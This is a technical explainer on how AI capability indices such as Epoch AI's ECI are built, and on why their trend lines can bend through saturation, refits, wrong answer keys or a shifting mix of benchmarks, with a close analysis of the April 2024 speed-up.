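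Epoch AI switched to this approach in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. We can find the probability that one model is more capable than another from the share of draws in which it scores higher. The models' separate uncertainty intervals aren't enough to find this probability, because errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift both models' scores in the same direction.

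Epoch AI fits the index using only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so nothing in the calculation pushes the index toward a steady trend over time.

Epoch AI fixes the scale's arbitrary zero and unit by converting every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In the 2025 paper, for example, the raw capability estimates were 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. Converting this gap of 0.84 to 20 points would make each raw unit equal to 23.8 points. GPT-4, with a raw estimate of 1.60, would then be at 125.

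The paper's estimate of 0.55 units of progress a year equals about 13 points a year on the index. In September 2026, Alexander Barry, who leads Epoch AI's work on the index, estimated the pace since the introduction of reasoning models at 14 points a year. The two anchor models have no error bars because each keeps the same score in every draw. Any other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

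### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. The steepness is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. In the table, the rows up to 150 show Epoch AI's expected scores, and the last two rows follow from the same formula.

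| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 175 | 91% | 99.8% |

Between 140 and 150 on Epoch AI's scale, scores rise by 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Between 165 and 175, they rise by less than 2 points on ARC-AGI and about 9 on WeirdML. In a weighted-average index, ARC-AGI would make progress look fast for about a year and then contribute almost nothing, while WeirdML would add a smaller amount each year for much longer.

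ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML for ranking models near an ECI of 145, because a small difference in capability there makes a large difference in ARC-AGI score. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result at that level carries about seven times as much information as a WeirdML result. The advantage shrinks as models improve and disappears at an ECI of about 163, where models are expected to score 98% on ARC-AGI and 81% on WeirdML. For stronger models, WeirdML is more informative.

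### What a saturated benchmark contributes

An average of benchmark scores flattens when a component saturates, because that component has few points left to add. The ECI estimates the capability that best accounts for the scores, so a high score on an easy benchmark cannot limit it in the same way. Because the ECI relates scores to capability through a logistic curve, the same gain in score implies a larger gain in capability near the top of a benchmark. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.21, an increase from 50% to 51% implies 0.19 more ECI points, and an increase from 98% to 99% implies about 3.3.

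Noise makes a nearly saturated benchmark much less useful, because small errors in the last few points of its score become large errors in estimated capability. If scores were exact, it would be as useful as any other benchmark.

Statisticians measure the precision of an estimate by its information, which is one divided by the squared standard error. When capability rises by one unit, the expected score rises by αs(1 − s). The variance of the score is 4n²s(1 − s). Squaring the sensitivity and dividing by the variance gives the information in one score:

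information = α²s(1 − s) / (4n²)

It therefore shrinks in proportion to s(1 − s). The next table uses a steepness of 0.21 and n = 0.1.

| Score | ECI points implied by one more point of score | Noise in the score | Resulting error in ECI | Information relative to a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 10 points | 1.9 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 8 points | 2.4 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 6 points | 3.2 | 36% |
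| 95% | 1.1 | 4.4 points | 4.4 | 19% |
| 98% | 3.3 | 2.8 points | 6.8 | 8% |

The error is also lopsided near the ceiling. With noise of 2.8 percentage points, a score of 98% is consistent with an expected score of about 95%, which would put the model 14 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, or with one of 99.9%, which would put it 33 points above. The score therefore sets a rough lower bound on the model's capability but gives little information about how far above that bound the model is.

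*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, estimates how precisely a score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post assumes that the noise is the same at every score, but notes that real scores scatter less near 0% and 100%. Under Epoch AI's rule, in which the noise shrinks there, the error at 95% would be about 1.7, still more than twice the error at 50%.

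We can apply the same formula to the four-benchmark basket with difficulties 110, 120, 130 and 140. For the table, we assume known difficulties and equal noise on all four benchmarks, and we scale the errors so that the error at capability 130 is 1.

| True capability | Weighted average | Latent estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 62 | 130 | 1.0 |
| 140 | 84 | 140 | 1.1 |
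| 150 | 96.5 | 150 | 2.0 |
| 160 | 99.5 | 160 | 4.8 |

As the benchmarks saturate, the average flattens, while the latent estimate continues in a straight line with a growing error. Both effects occur because the basket's sensitivity, G(θ), falls. G(θ) sets the slope of the average, and when all components have the same weight, steepness and noise, the information in the basket is proportional to it, so the latent estimate becomes less precise.

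Each benchmark's influence on the latent estimate also changes with the model's capability. For the model at 150, the benchmark with difficulty 140 supplies 84% of the information, the one at 130 supplies 14%, and the two easiest together supply about 2%. In the average, each benchmark always has a weight of 25%.

Swapping benchmarks therefore affects the latent estimate much less than the average score. Replacing the two easiest benchmarks with two at difficulties 150 and 160 lowered the average score of the model at capability 140 from 84 to 38. If the estimated curves and difficulties are right, the model's latent estimate would stay at 140, apart from noise, and the estimate's error would shrink by about 11%.

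A saturated benchmark still helps place weaker models. GSM8K can't separate today's best models, but in Epoch AI's data the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 17%, 34% and 70% on it. Results like these help determine the early part of the index line, so removing GSM8K would make the estimates for 2023 less certain.

An unexpectedly low score on a saturated benchmark can also have a large effect on the fit. If the expected score is 99% and n is 0.1, the standard deviation is 2 points, so a score of 90% would be more than four standard deviations too low. To account for it, the fit would have to lower the model's estimated capability or raise the benchmark's estimated noise.

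If no one adds harder benchmarks, new models eventually drop out of the index, because Epoch AI does not report an ECI for a model without at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2 stay in that range across 22 points of capability, so benchmarks must be no more than 5.5 points apart in difficulty for every model to have four scores in the range. At 14 points of progress a year, this takes two or three harder benchmarks a year if testers run every model on all of them.

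Testers don't come close to that. In the dataset of Ho and colleagues, just under a fifth of possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. With that coverage, the index would need about 13 harder benchmarks a year, or fewer if testers concentrate on the best models. The old four-benchmark basket could not support such an index, because its benchmarks are 10 units apart in difficulty and no model can have more than three scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

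### How the 2025 version worked

Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the same logistic equation with a simpler estimator, regularised least squares, which finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its steepness to 1.

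Least squares gives a 3-point miss the same penalty whatever the expected score. Under the beta distribution with n = 0.1, a 3-point miss is 0.3 standard deviations when the expected score is 50%, but more than one standard deviation when it is 98%. As a result, a score of 98% had less than 1% of the influence of a score of 50% on the same benchmark under the old estimator, compared with about 8% under the formula above. The newer estimator makes better use of the data if the beta distribution is accurate near the ceiling, but is more exposed to error otherwise.

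The older method also treated all benchmarks as equally noisy, and it did not produce a probability distribution for each capability. The paper's error bars show how far one model's estimated capability can move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. Epoch AI later obtained intervals by refitting the index to random resamples of the scores, and then adopted the Bayesian model.

### How well one number fits the scores

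The logistic model's mean squared error was 0.0098, which means its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A single benchmark score is therefore a rough guide to overall capability, and most of the index's precision comes from combining many scores. Models in the dataset had about seven each.

The statistical model explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It fit less well where developers' strengths differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

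Ho and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping a random part of the set and refitting the model 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. These results support the overall rate, but random dropping cannot reveal a bias that most benchmarks share.

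The paper also checked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. It counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading developer had ever published a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set, less than three months of progress at the measured rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result is not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

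The most independent check used METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that had both measures and fitted a straight line relating estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the remaining models, estimated capability explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit is easy to get with so few.

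The combined scale therefore predicted an outside measure better than a typical single benchmark did. But METR's time horizon covers only software tasks, so agreement with it is weaker evidence about other skills. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so the same comparison today would not be an independent test.

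## How a latent scale can still shift or bend

The ECI does not level off when its components saturate, but it is still an estimate. Its line can bend if the fitted curves are wrong near the top, if Epoch AI adds data and fits everything again, or if new benchmarks test different skills from the old ones.

### Few tests harder than the best model

Few benchmarks have a difficulty above the best model's estimated ability, so that estimate depends on a handful of informative scores. The table uses Epoch AI's published data on models released up to June 2026.

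| Model | ECI | Interval | Points below the estimate | Points above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 135.3 to 142.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4 to 165.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |

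The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost twice as wide as the one for GPT-4o, and nearly all the extra width lies above the estimate. High scores on the hardest available tests produce this kind of lopsided error. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval extends 9 points above its estimate, which equals nearly eight months of progress at 14 points a year.

Wide intervals probably come from sparse testing as well as thin headroom. In the same data, GLM-4.6 has an interval 15 points wide at an ECI of 141, and Qwen3-Max has one 19 points wide at 144. Both models are far below the leaders, so the likely reason is that testers ran them on few benchmarks. New models also tend to have few scores, which widens their intervals however hard the tests are. Epoch AI calculated these intervals with the method it used before its Bayesian model, which is why even GPT-5, an anchor of the scale, has one.

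Small errors in the top scores matter for a frontier line because it includes only record scores. Claude Fable 5 came out almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 0.3 points lower, so on these figures it set no record. If its estimate rose by half a point, the line would gain a new step in June.

Random error makes the end of the line uncertain, but an error in a benchmark's estimated steepness can bend it. Suppose a new, hard benchmark has a true steepness of 0.21, but only a few models have taken it, so the fit relies on values typical of other benchmarks and estimates 0.14. A model that improves from 50% to 90% on this test has gained 10.5 points of capability, but the fit estimates a gain of 15.7. If the estimates for the best models rest mainly on this test, the line rises 50% faster than it should until more models take the test and a later fit corrects the steepness.

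A publisher can watch for this problem because a latent scale puts benchmarks and models on the same scale. datamager suggests keeping at least three tests harder than the best model, letting no test supply more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test that will saturate within six months. In mid-2026, only two of the tests in datamager's index were harder than the best model. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports a similar weakness in a system that rates models on 18 abilities. The system's first version has no questions above difficulty level 5, which makes its estimates for the most capable models less reliable.

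datamager also forecast when each of Artificial Analysis's tests would saturate. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had until about October, and Artificial Analysis replaced it in early September. τ³-Banking was supposed to remain useful beyond 2028, but Artificial Analysis replaced it on the same day. So a forecast of this kind can help a publisher plan for saturation, but it cannot predict changes that a publisher makes for other reasons.

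### Wrong answer keys that nobody has found

The ECI's logistic curve assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100%. Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for known errors, but it can't correct for errors that no one has found. If 2% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a model never matches one of them, its score can't exceed 98%, however capable it is.

On the logistic curve, a score s puts a model this far above the benchmark's difficulty:

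distance = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

With a score of 98% and a steepness α of 0.21, the distance is ln(49) / 0.21, or 18.5 points. Even a perfect model's estimate from this benchmark can be no more than 18.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The next table shows how the estimate falls behind true ability as models improve, assuming we know the benchmark's difficulty and steepness.

| True distance above the difficulty | Estimate with 2% wrong keys | Estimate with 5% wrong keys |
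|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 15.9 | 12.8 |
| 30 | 18.1 | 13.8 |
| 40 | 18.5 | 14.0 |

If 2% of questions have wrong answer keys, four equal steps of 10 points appear as steps of 9.4, 6.7, 2.2 and 0.4. The latent scale flattens as a weighted average does near its ceiling, even though the latent scale has no ceiling of its own.

In the full index, harder benchmarks pull the estimate back up. How much they help depends on how strongly a near-ceiling score counts against a higher estimate. Under Epoch AI's noise model, with noise of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty is about nine times less likely to score 98% than one 18.5 points above it. One benchmark with a score like this could not outweigh several good tests at the model's level, but a few together would noticeably lower the estimate. Hidden errors also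 matter more under the Bayesian model than under least squares.

The risk is greatest for benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, that are close to saturation but still run on new models. The oldest tests in the index probably do little harm to the estimates for today's best models, because testers rarely run new models on them.

When Epoch AI corrects for errors it finds, the line can bend the other way. On the old FrontierMath, an increase in raw score from 40% to 50% implied half as much progress as an increase from 10% to 20%. After we divide the scores by the ceiling of 57%, the first increase implies about a fifth more progress than the second. The correction stretches the top of the scale, where strong models score.

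Overestimating the error rate would stretch the top of the scale too far. If the old FrontierMath's real ceiling were 60% because some flawed problems still had usable answers, a model that scored 55% would seem to be at 96% of the maximum instead of 92%. With a steepness of 0.21, that would place the model 4.4 points too high.

### When a new fit changes old scores

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another. According to Epoch AI, a model's ECI may shift slightly as new models and results are added, even if the model's own data stay the same.

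Gemini 3 Pro's estimated ECI fell by 0.56 points between two versions of the data. It was 153.99 (interval 151.54 to 158.38) in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration, and 153.43 (interval 150.88 to 160.43) in the later data that include the models of June 2026. The drop equals about two weeks of progress, but it is almost twice the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, so a shift of this size could change which model holds the record. The interval also widened by 2.7 points, mostly at its upper end.

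The index has grown from nearly 40 benchmarks in Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, to 59 in the current list. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number as 41. Adding this many benchmarks can change the estimated difficulty of older tests, because each new benchmark brings more models into comparison with one another.

Some of these changes cannot produce a bend. Suppose noise places one anchor model, GPT-5, a point too close to the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that the conversion stretches 19 points into 20. Every distance on the scale then grows by about 5%, and a model that belongs at 170 gets 172.1. The whole line becomes steeper, but the ratio between a fast year of progress and a slow one stays the same. Epoch AI therefore treats the absolute slope as meaningless and only relative changes in slope as informative.

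Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two calibration points as it adds models and benchmarks, though its rough plan at launch was to keep them. Choosing two other models would change all the published numbers, but for the same reason it would not bend the line.

A refit produces a bend when it changes the spacing in only one part of the scale. Suppose that the link between older and newer benchmarks depends on a few models, as it does between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and that new results show the newer tests are 2 points harder, relative to the older ones, than Epoch AI had estimated. If both anchors lie on the newer side, models that took only the older tests drop by 2 points. If the models of a single year span the gap, that year's progress rises from 14 points to 16, while the years before and after keep their slopes.

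The spacing between models on a latent scale can change a lot while their ranking barely changes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to build a latent quality scale for AI models, and estimated that the price of a given level of quality was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks that an audit had flagged as possibly contaminated (their questions may have leaked into training data). The rankings before and after agreed at 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate.

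Zhu's index combines the quality scale with price data, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to the ECI. The effect still shows that a publisher who checks only whether the ranking holds when the benchmarks change could miss a large change in the measured trend.

Using each model's best result can also raise its score slightly. Epoch AI's data list at least five settings for Claude Opus 4.6 but only one for GPT-4.1. If four settings are equally good and each result has a random error of 3 percentage points, the highest of the four will overstate the model's score by about 3 percentage points on average. Near the middle of a benchmark with a steepness of 0.21, that adds 0.6 ECI points, or roughly two weeks of progress. If testers try more settings on each new generation, the line rises slightly too fast.

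### When one axis is not enough

The ECI's single axis makes sense only if benchmarks largely agree on the ranking of models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them, so a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others.

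Part of this agreement comes from progress over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. Two tests of quite different skills would correlate strongly if developers improved both skills every year.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in benchmark scores after general capability is removed. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation among models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it works much like an overall score.

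The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agentic tests, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the word "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

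The analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are. Epoch AI also offers two explanations for the strong first component. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Both would produce similar scores. In the second case, a single scale would keep fitting the data only as long as developers improved all the abilities at similar rates.

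A four-axis Bayesian version of the index, built in 2026, gives each model four abilities:

- fluid intelligence, which mainly reflects visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities
- "legacy QA", which mainly reflects older question-answering tests

The multi-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version did, by about 1,000 units on a cross-validation measure, with an uncertainty of 33. Some of that advantage comes from the human test-takers. Ordinary people solve visual puzzles easily and do badly on graduate-level science, while many AI models do the reverse, and no single axis can fit both groups.

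The scores alone were not enough to determine the four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at every skill, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis. The assumption about releases also builds an expectation of progress into the estimates. The ECI avoids this by ignoring release dates.

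The eight benchmarks that most purely define the "legacy QA" axis have no results for models released after mid-2024. The early part of any long trend line therefore depends heavily on skills that no one has measured in the newest models, while the recent part depends more on agentic tasks. Epoch AI's current list includes agentic tests, such as OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index, that are too new to have results for most early models.

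A shift like this can look like a change in the rate of progress. In the next table, knowledge and agentic skill start at the same level, and then knowledge improves by 10 points every year and agentic skill by 20. In the "changing mix" column, agentic tests make up 20% of the evidence for models up to year 1 and 60% for models from year 2 onward. In the last column, they make up 60% for every model.

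| Year | Knowledge | Agentic skill | Index, changing mix | Index, constant mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 160 | 170 | 162 | 166 |
| 2 | 170 | 190 | 182 | 182 |
| 3 | 180 | 210 | 198 | 198 |

With the changing mix, the index gains 12 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 16 in the third. This looks like a burst of progress followed by a faster pace than before, though neither skill sped up. With the constant mix, the index gains 16 points every year. The false bend appears because nobody ran the new agentic tests on the early models, so a publisher could remove it by running them on the old models that are still available.

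If agentic skill grew more slowly than knowledge, the same shift would make progress appear to slow. The effect would disappear only if both skills improved at the same rate. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which depend less on the overall mix.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection than the lack of a natural unit. It argues that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing. This objection also applies to weighted averages, and it is a reason to look at what the benchmarks test before reading much into a bend.

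### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis describes version 1 of its Progress Index, from October 2026, as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. The index's curve shows the highest score to date, and each model appears at its highest-scoring effort setting.

The Progress Index has more consistent data than the ECI because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and can give all models the same prompts and settings, while Epoch AI combines its own results with outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Artificial Analysis also still runs some tests that have left the Intelligence Index, listing IFBench, GDPval-AA and the full 70-question version of CritPt among its additional evaluations. New results on these tests can connect today's models to those of early 2026. But Artificial Analysis has retired MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and MATH-500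 from active reporting, which weakens the connection to the models of 2024.

The new scale also started with plenty of headroom if it uses the components of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. But it is vulnerable to a changing mix of skills, because many older models have never been run on the newer agentic evaluations.

Artificial Analysis says the scale "stays consistent over time", which could mean either that it refits all models together or that it fixes each model's score on publication. Refitting makes the scale consistent at any given moment, but a model's score can change from one month to the next. Fixing the scores keeps them the same, but also preserves any mistakes in them.

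The difference also affects Artificial Analysis's charts of how the price and speed of a given level of capability have changed, because those charts use Progress Index thresholds. If a refit moved a cheap model from just below a threshold to just above it, the price chart would show that level of capability becoming cheap earlier, though no price had changed.

### Fixing the scores of old models

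datamager's index takes the second approach and never changes an old model's score. The SAT keeps its scale stable by reusing some questions whose difficulty is already known. datamager argues that this doesn't work for AI, because benchmark questions leak into training data, and uses the models as fixed points instead. The scale has o1 at 1200, GPT-4 Turbo at 530 and GPT-5 at 1571. In mid-2026 the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at 1900.

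When a new benchmark arrives, the publisher tests some old models on it. Their capabilities are already fixed, so their scores determine the benchmark's difficulty and steepness. Suppose two old models, fixed at 130 and 140, score 12% and 50%. The benchmark then has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, so a new model that scores 88% on it must be at 150.

datamager replayed four versions of the Intelligence Index in this way. Adding new benchmarks changed the old scores by exactly zero, but the method guarantees that result, so it is not evidence that the scores are right. A more informative check was to measure the old models again on a new set of benchmarks, and their scores stayed within 1%. If the same models had also served to calibrate those benchmarks, some of this agreement would be automatic.

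Freezing keeps a score quoted last year valid and prevents past bends from appearing or disappearing after the fact. It also makes forecasts easier to check. datamager projected that the best model would reach between 2346 and 2667 by the end of 2027, based on a pace of 302 or 519 points a year. A later refit cannot make that projection look better or worse by moving the old scores.

The method also keeps any errors in old estimates and can pass them on to new models. Suppose the second model in the example was really at 140, but its developer had tuned it to the old tests, which led the publisher to fix it at 142. The two models still score 12% and 50% on the new benchmark, so the publisher estimates the benchmark's difficulty at 142 and its steepness at 0.167. A new model that is really at 150 scores 88% and gets an estimate of 154, and one at 160 scores 98% and gets 166. The 2-point error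 in one old estimate makes all later progress look 20% faster than it was.

Calibrating each benchmark on many old models would average out random errors, but not errors the models share. If developers had tuned most of the old models to the same public tests, all of their fixed scores would be too high. Freezing does not protect against later leaks either. Once a calibrated benchmark's questions leak, new models score higher on it, and the index places them too high.

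Freezing scores also makes errors harder to correct. After Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath, it could rescale the old results and refit every model. A publisher with frozen scores would have to either keep any estimate based on the faulty answer keys or break its own rule.

datamager's scale has a bend of its own. The published scores imply a pace of about 550 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 360 a year from GPT-5 to mid-2026. We know that no refit of old scores caused this apparent slowdown, because there were none. But a badly calibrated new benchmark could have caused it, or the shortage of tests harder than the best model.

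A publisher can use both approaches. Epoch AI already freezes two models and refits the rest. Any publisher could also archive a dated copy of every version of its scores, as statistics offices do with GDP estimates. Readers could then use the latest fit for the best current estimate and check older fits to see when a bend first appeared.

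## Testing whether a bend comes from the models or from the index

An index line can bend because models start improving faster or slower, the publisher changes the set of benchmarks, component benchmarks approach their maximum scores, or a latent scale has errors at one end. A reader can investigate by recomputing the line on a fixed set of benchmarks, dividing its slope by the index's sensitivity, leaving components out, looking up the revision dates, and comparing the line with a measure built differently. Each check can rule out some of these causes but not all of them.

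### What each check can show

If the bend disappears when a publisher scores every model on the same components, a change in components caused it. If the bend remains, saturation may still be the cause, because scores on a fixed set of components flatten as those components saturate. The check also rarely covers a long period. In 2026 no version of the Intelligence Index lasted longer than about five and a half months, and components that suited the models of 2023 barely register improvements today.

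Dividing the slope by the sensitivity corrects for saturation. GPQA Diamond is a convenient test case because its questions stayed the same and four of the record scores on Vals AI's list were set about seven months apart. We correct each score for guessing, so that 25% counts as zero, and then take ln(s/(1 − s)) of the corrected score s, which rises linearly with capability if the logistic curve is right.

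| Record models | Period | Gain in score | Gain after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 22.9 points | 1.26 |
| o1 to Grok 4 | December 2024 to July 2025 | 14.9 points | 1.08 |
| Grok 4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2025 to February 2026 | 7.4 points | 1.08 |

The score line lost two thirds of its slope while the converted line barely slowed, so saturation can account for nearly all of the flattening. But this result depends on the assumed ceiling. If the highest reachable score were 97%, the three converted gains would be 1.3, 1.3 and 1.9, and progress would appear to speed up in the last period. The last gain is also uncertain because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the gain could easily be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.5. The correction is least reliable for scores near the ceiling, which are the ones that most need correcting.

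Leaving out one component at a time exposes a bend that comes from a single test, but it can miss a bend that comes from several similar tests. In the basket with one benchmark at difficulty 120 and three at 150, the gain per step jumps from 10.1 to 28.9 points as models approach 150, although capability rises steadily. If we drop one of the three hard benchmarks, the gain still jumps from 10.1 to 25.9 points. It is safer to leave out whole groups of similar tests as well.

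A bend that starts on the day of an index revision may come from the revision, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a major model can be released in the same week, as GPT-6 Astra was. When a publisher refits a latent scale continually, an archived fit can take the place of a revision date. If last year's fit of the same models shows no bend, the refit or the data added since then produced it.

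It also matters which scores the publisher measured and which it estimated. Suppose Artificial Analysis had extended version 4.1 of its index back to January 2026 by estimating scores for models it no longer ran. GPT-5.2, which scored 50 under version 4.0, would get 42 if the estimate subtracted the average loss of the seven models scored under both versions, or 38 if it used the straight-line link. Claude Fable 5 had a measured score of 60 in June, so the line would rise 18 or 22 points in five months, compared with 15 under version 4.0. The estimates alone would make progress look about 20% or 50% faster.

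Comparing an index with a measure that uses different tasks, units and testers can rule out causes peculiar to the index, but not causes that affect both, such as developers concentrating their training on the kinds of task that both contain. If the two disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

### The bend of April 2024

The best-studied bend in a capability index is the 90% increase in the slope of the ECI's frontier line. Epoch AI found it in data on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. The regular index leaves out models from before 2023, so Epoch AI included older models with as few as three benchmark scores to get a longer stretch before the bend. Every record-setter had at least four scores. The extra data barely changed the ranking, and no model moved more than five places.

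Epoch AI then fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more free parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The kinked line had the better (lower) score on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. These gaps amount to relative support for the kinked line of about 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data with replacement, the kinked line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC.

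The random redraws also give a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and an interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. As Epoch AI describes it, the procedure redraws the models but keeps their estimated scores, so the intervals leave out errors in those scores.

### Sparse early data

Such errors are most likely in the oldest part of the line. Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5 set the records in the first four months, and the best score rose by 14.6 points from the first of them to the last. It then took almost two years to rise another 8 points.

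Epoch AI published the scores behind its fit, so anyone can rerun the regression. The table shows the results of doing so with the break fixed at 8 April 2024.

| Records used | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Without the three oldest | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| Only GPT-4 (March 2023) and later | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| All 17, with the four oldest scored 14 points lower | 14.6 | 14.8 | 1.0 |

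Epoch AI says that its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 models. In the table, the bend has the same direction with or without those models, but including them makes the speed-up look smaller. The ratio of 6.1 is hardly usable because only one record, GPT-4, lies well before the break.

As the last row shows, removing the bend would require the estimates for all four early models to be about 14 points too high. An error of that size is just within the 90% interval for GPT-3.5, which runs from 104 to 122 around an estimate of 118.6, and the other three intervals extend further down. All four estimates could be too high together if they depend on the same few old tests, but this is not the most likely explanation.

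In a newer analysis, Epoch AI left out models before GPT-4 and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using ECI data as of 1 September 2026. Non-reasoning models improved by 6.4 points a year and reasoning models by 14. GPT-4 strongly influences the slower line, and the interval for its score runs from 121 to 130. Moving GPT-4 to the bottom of that interval raises the pace of non-reasoning models to only 8.8 points a year. Sparse early data can therefore explain much of the uncertainty about the size of the bend, but probably not the bend itself.

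### A changed mix of benchmarks

A change in the mix of tests is harder to rule out. Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper also found a break in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Of the 39 benchmarks the paper lists, 17 came out before the break and 22 after it. None came out between GPQA in November 2023 and OSWorld on 11 April 2024, three days after the break in the ECI.

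Most of the older tests consist of short questions about text. The newer ones include repairing software, operating a computer and completing long tasks with tools. The scores on the two sides of the break therefore depend partly on different skills, which can bend the line even if progress on no single skill sped up.

Measures limited to one field are less exposed to this problem. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The mathematics index sped up even though it contains no agentic tests, so a shift towards such tests cannot have caused its bend.

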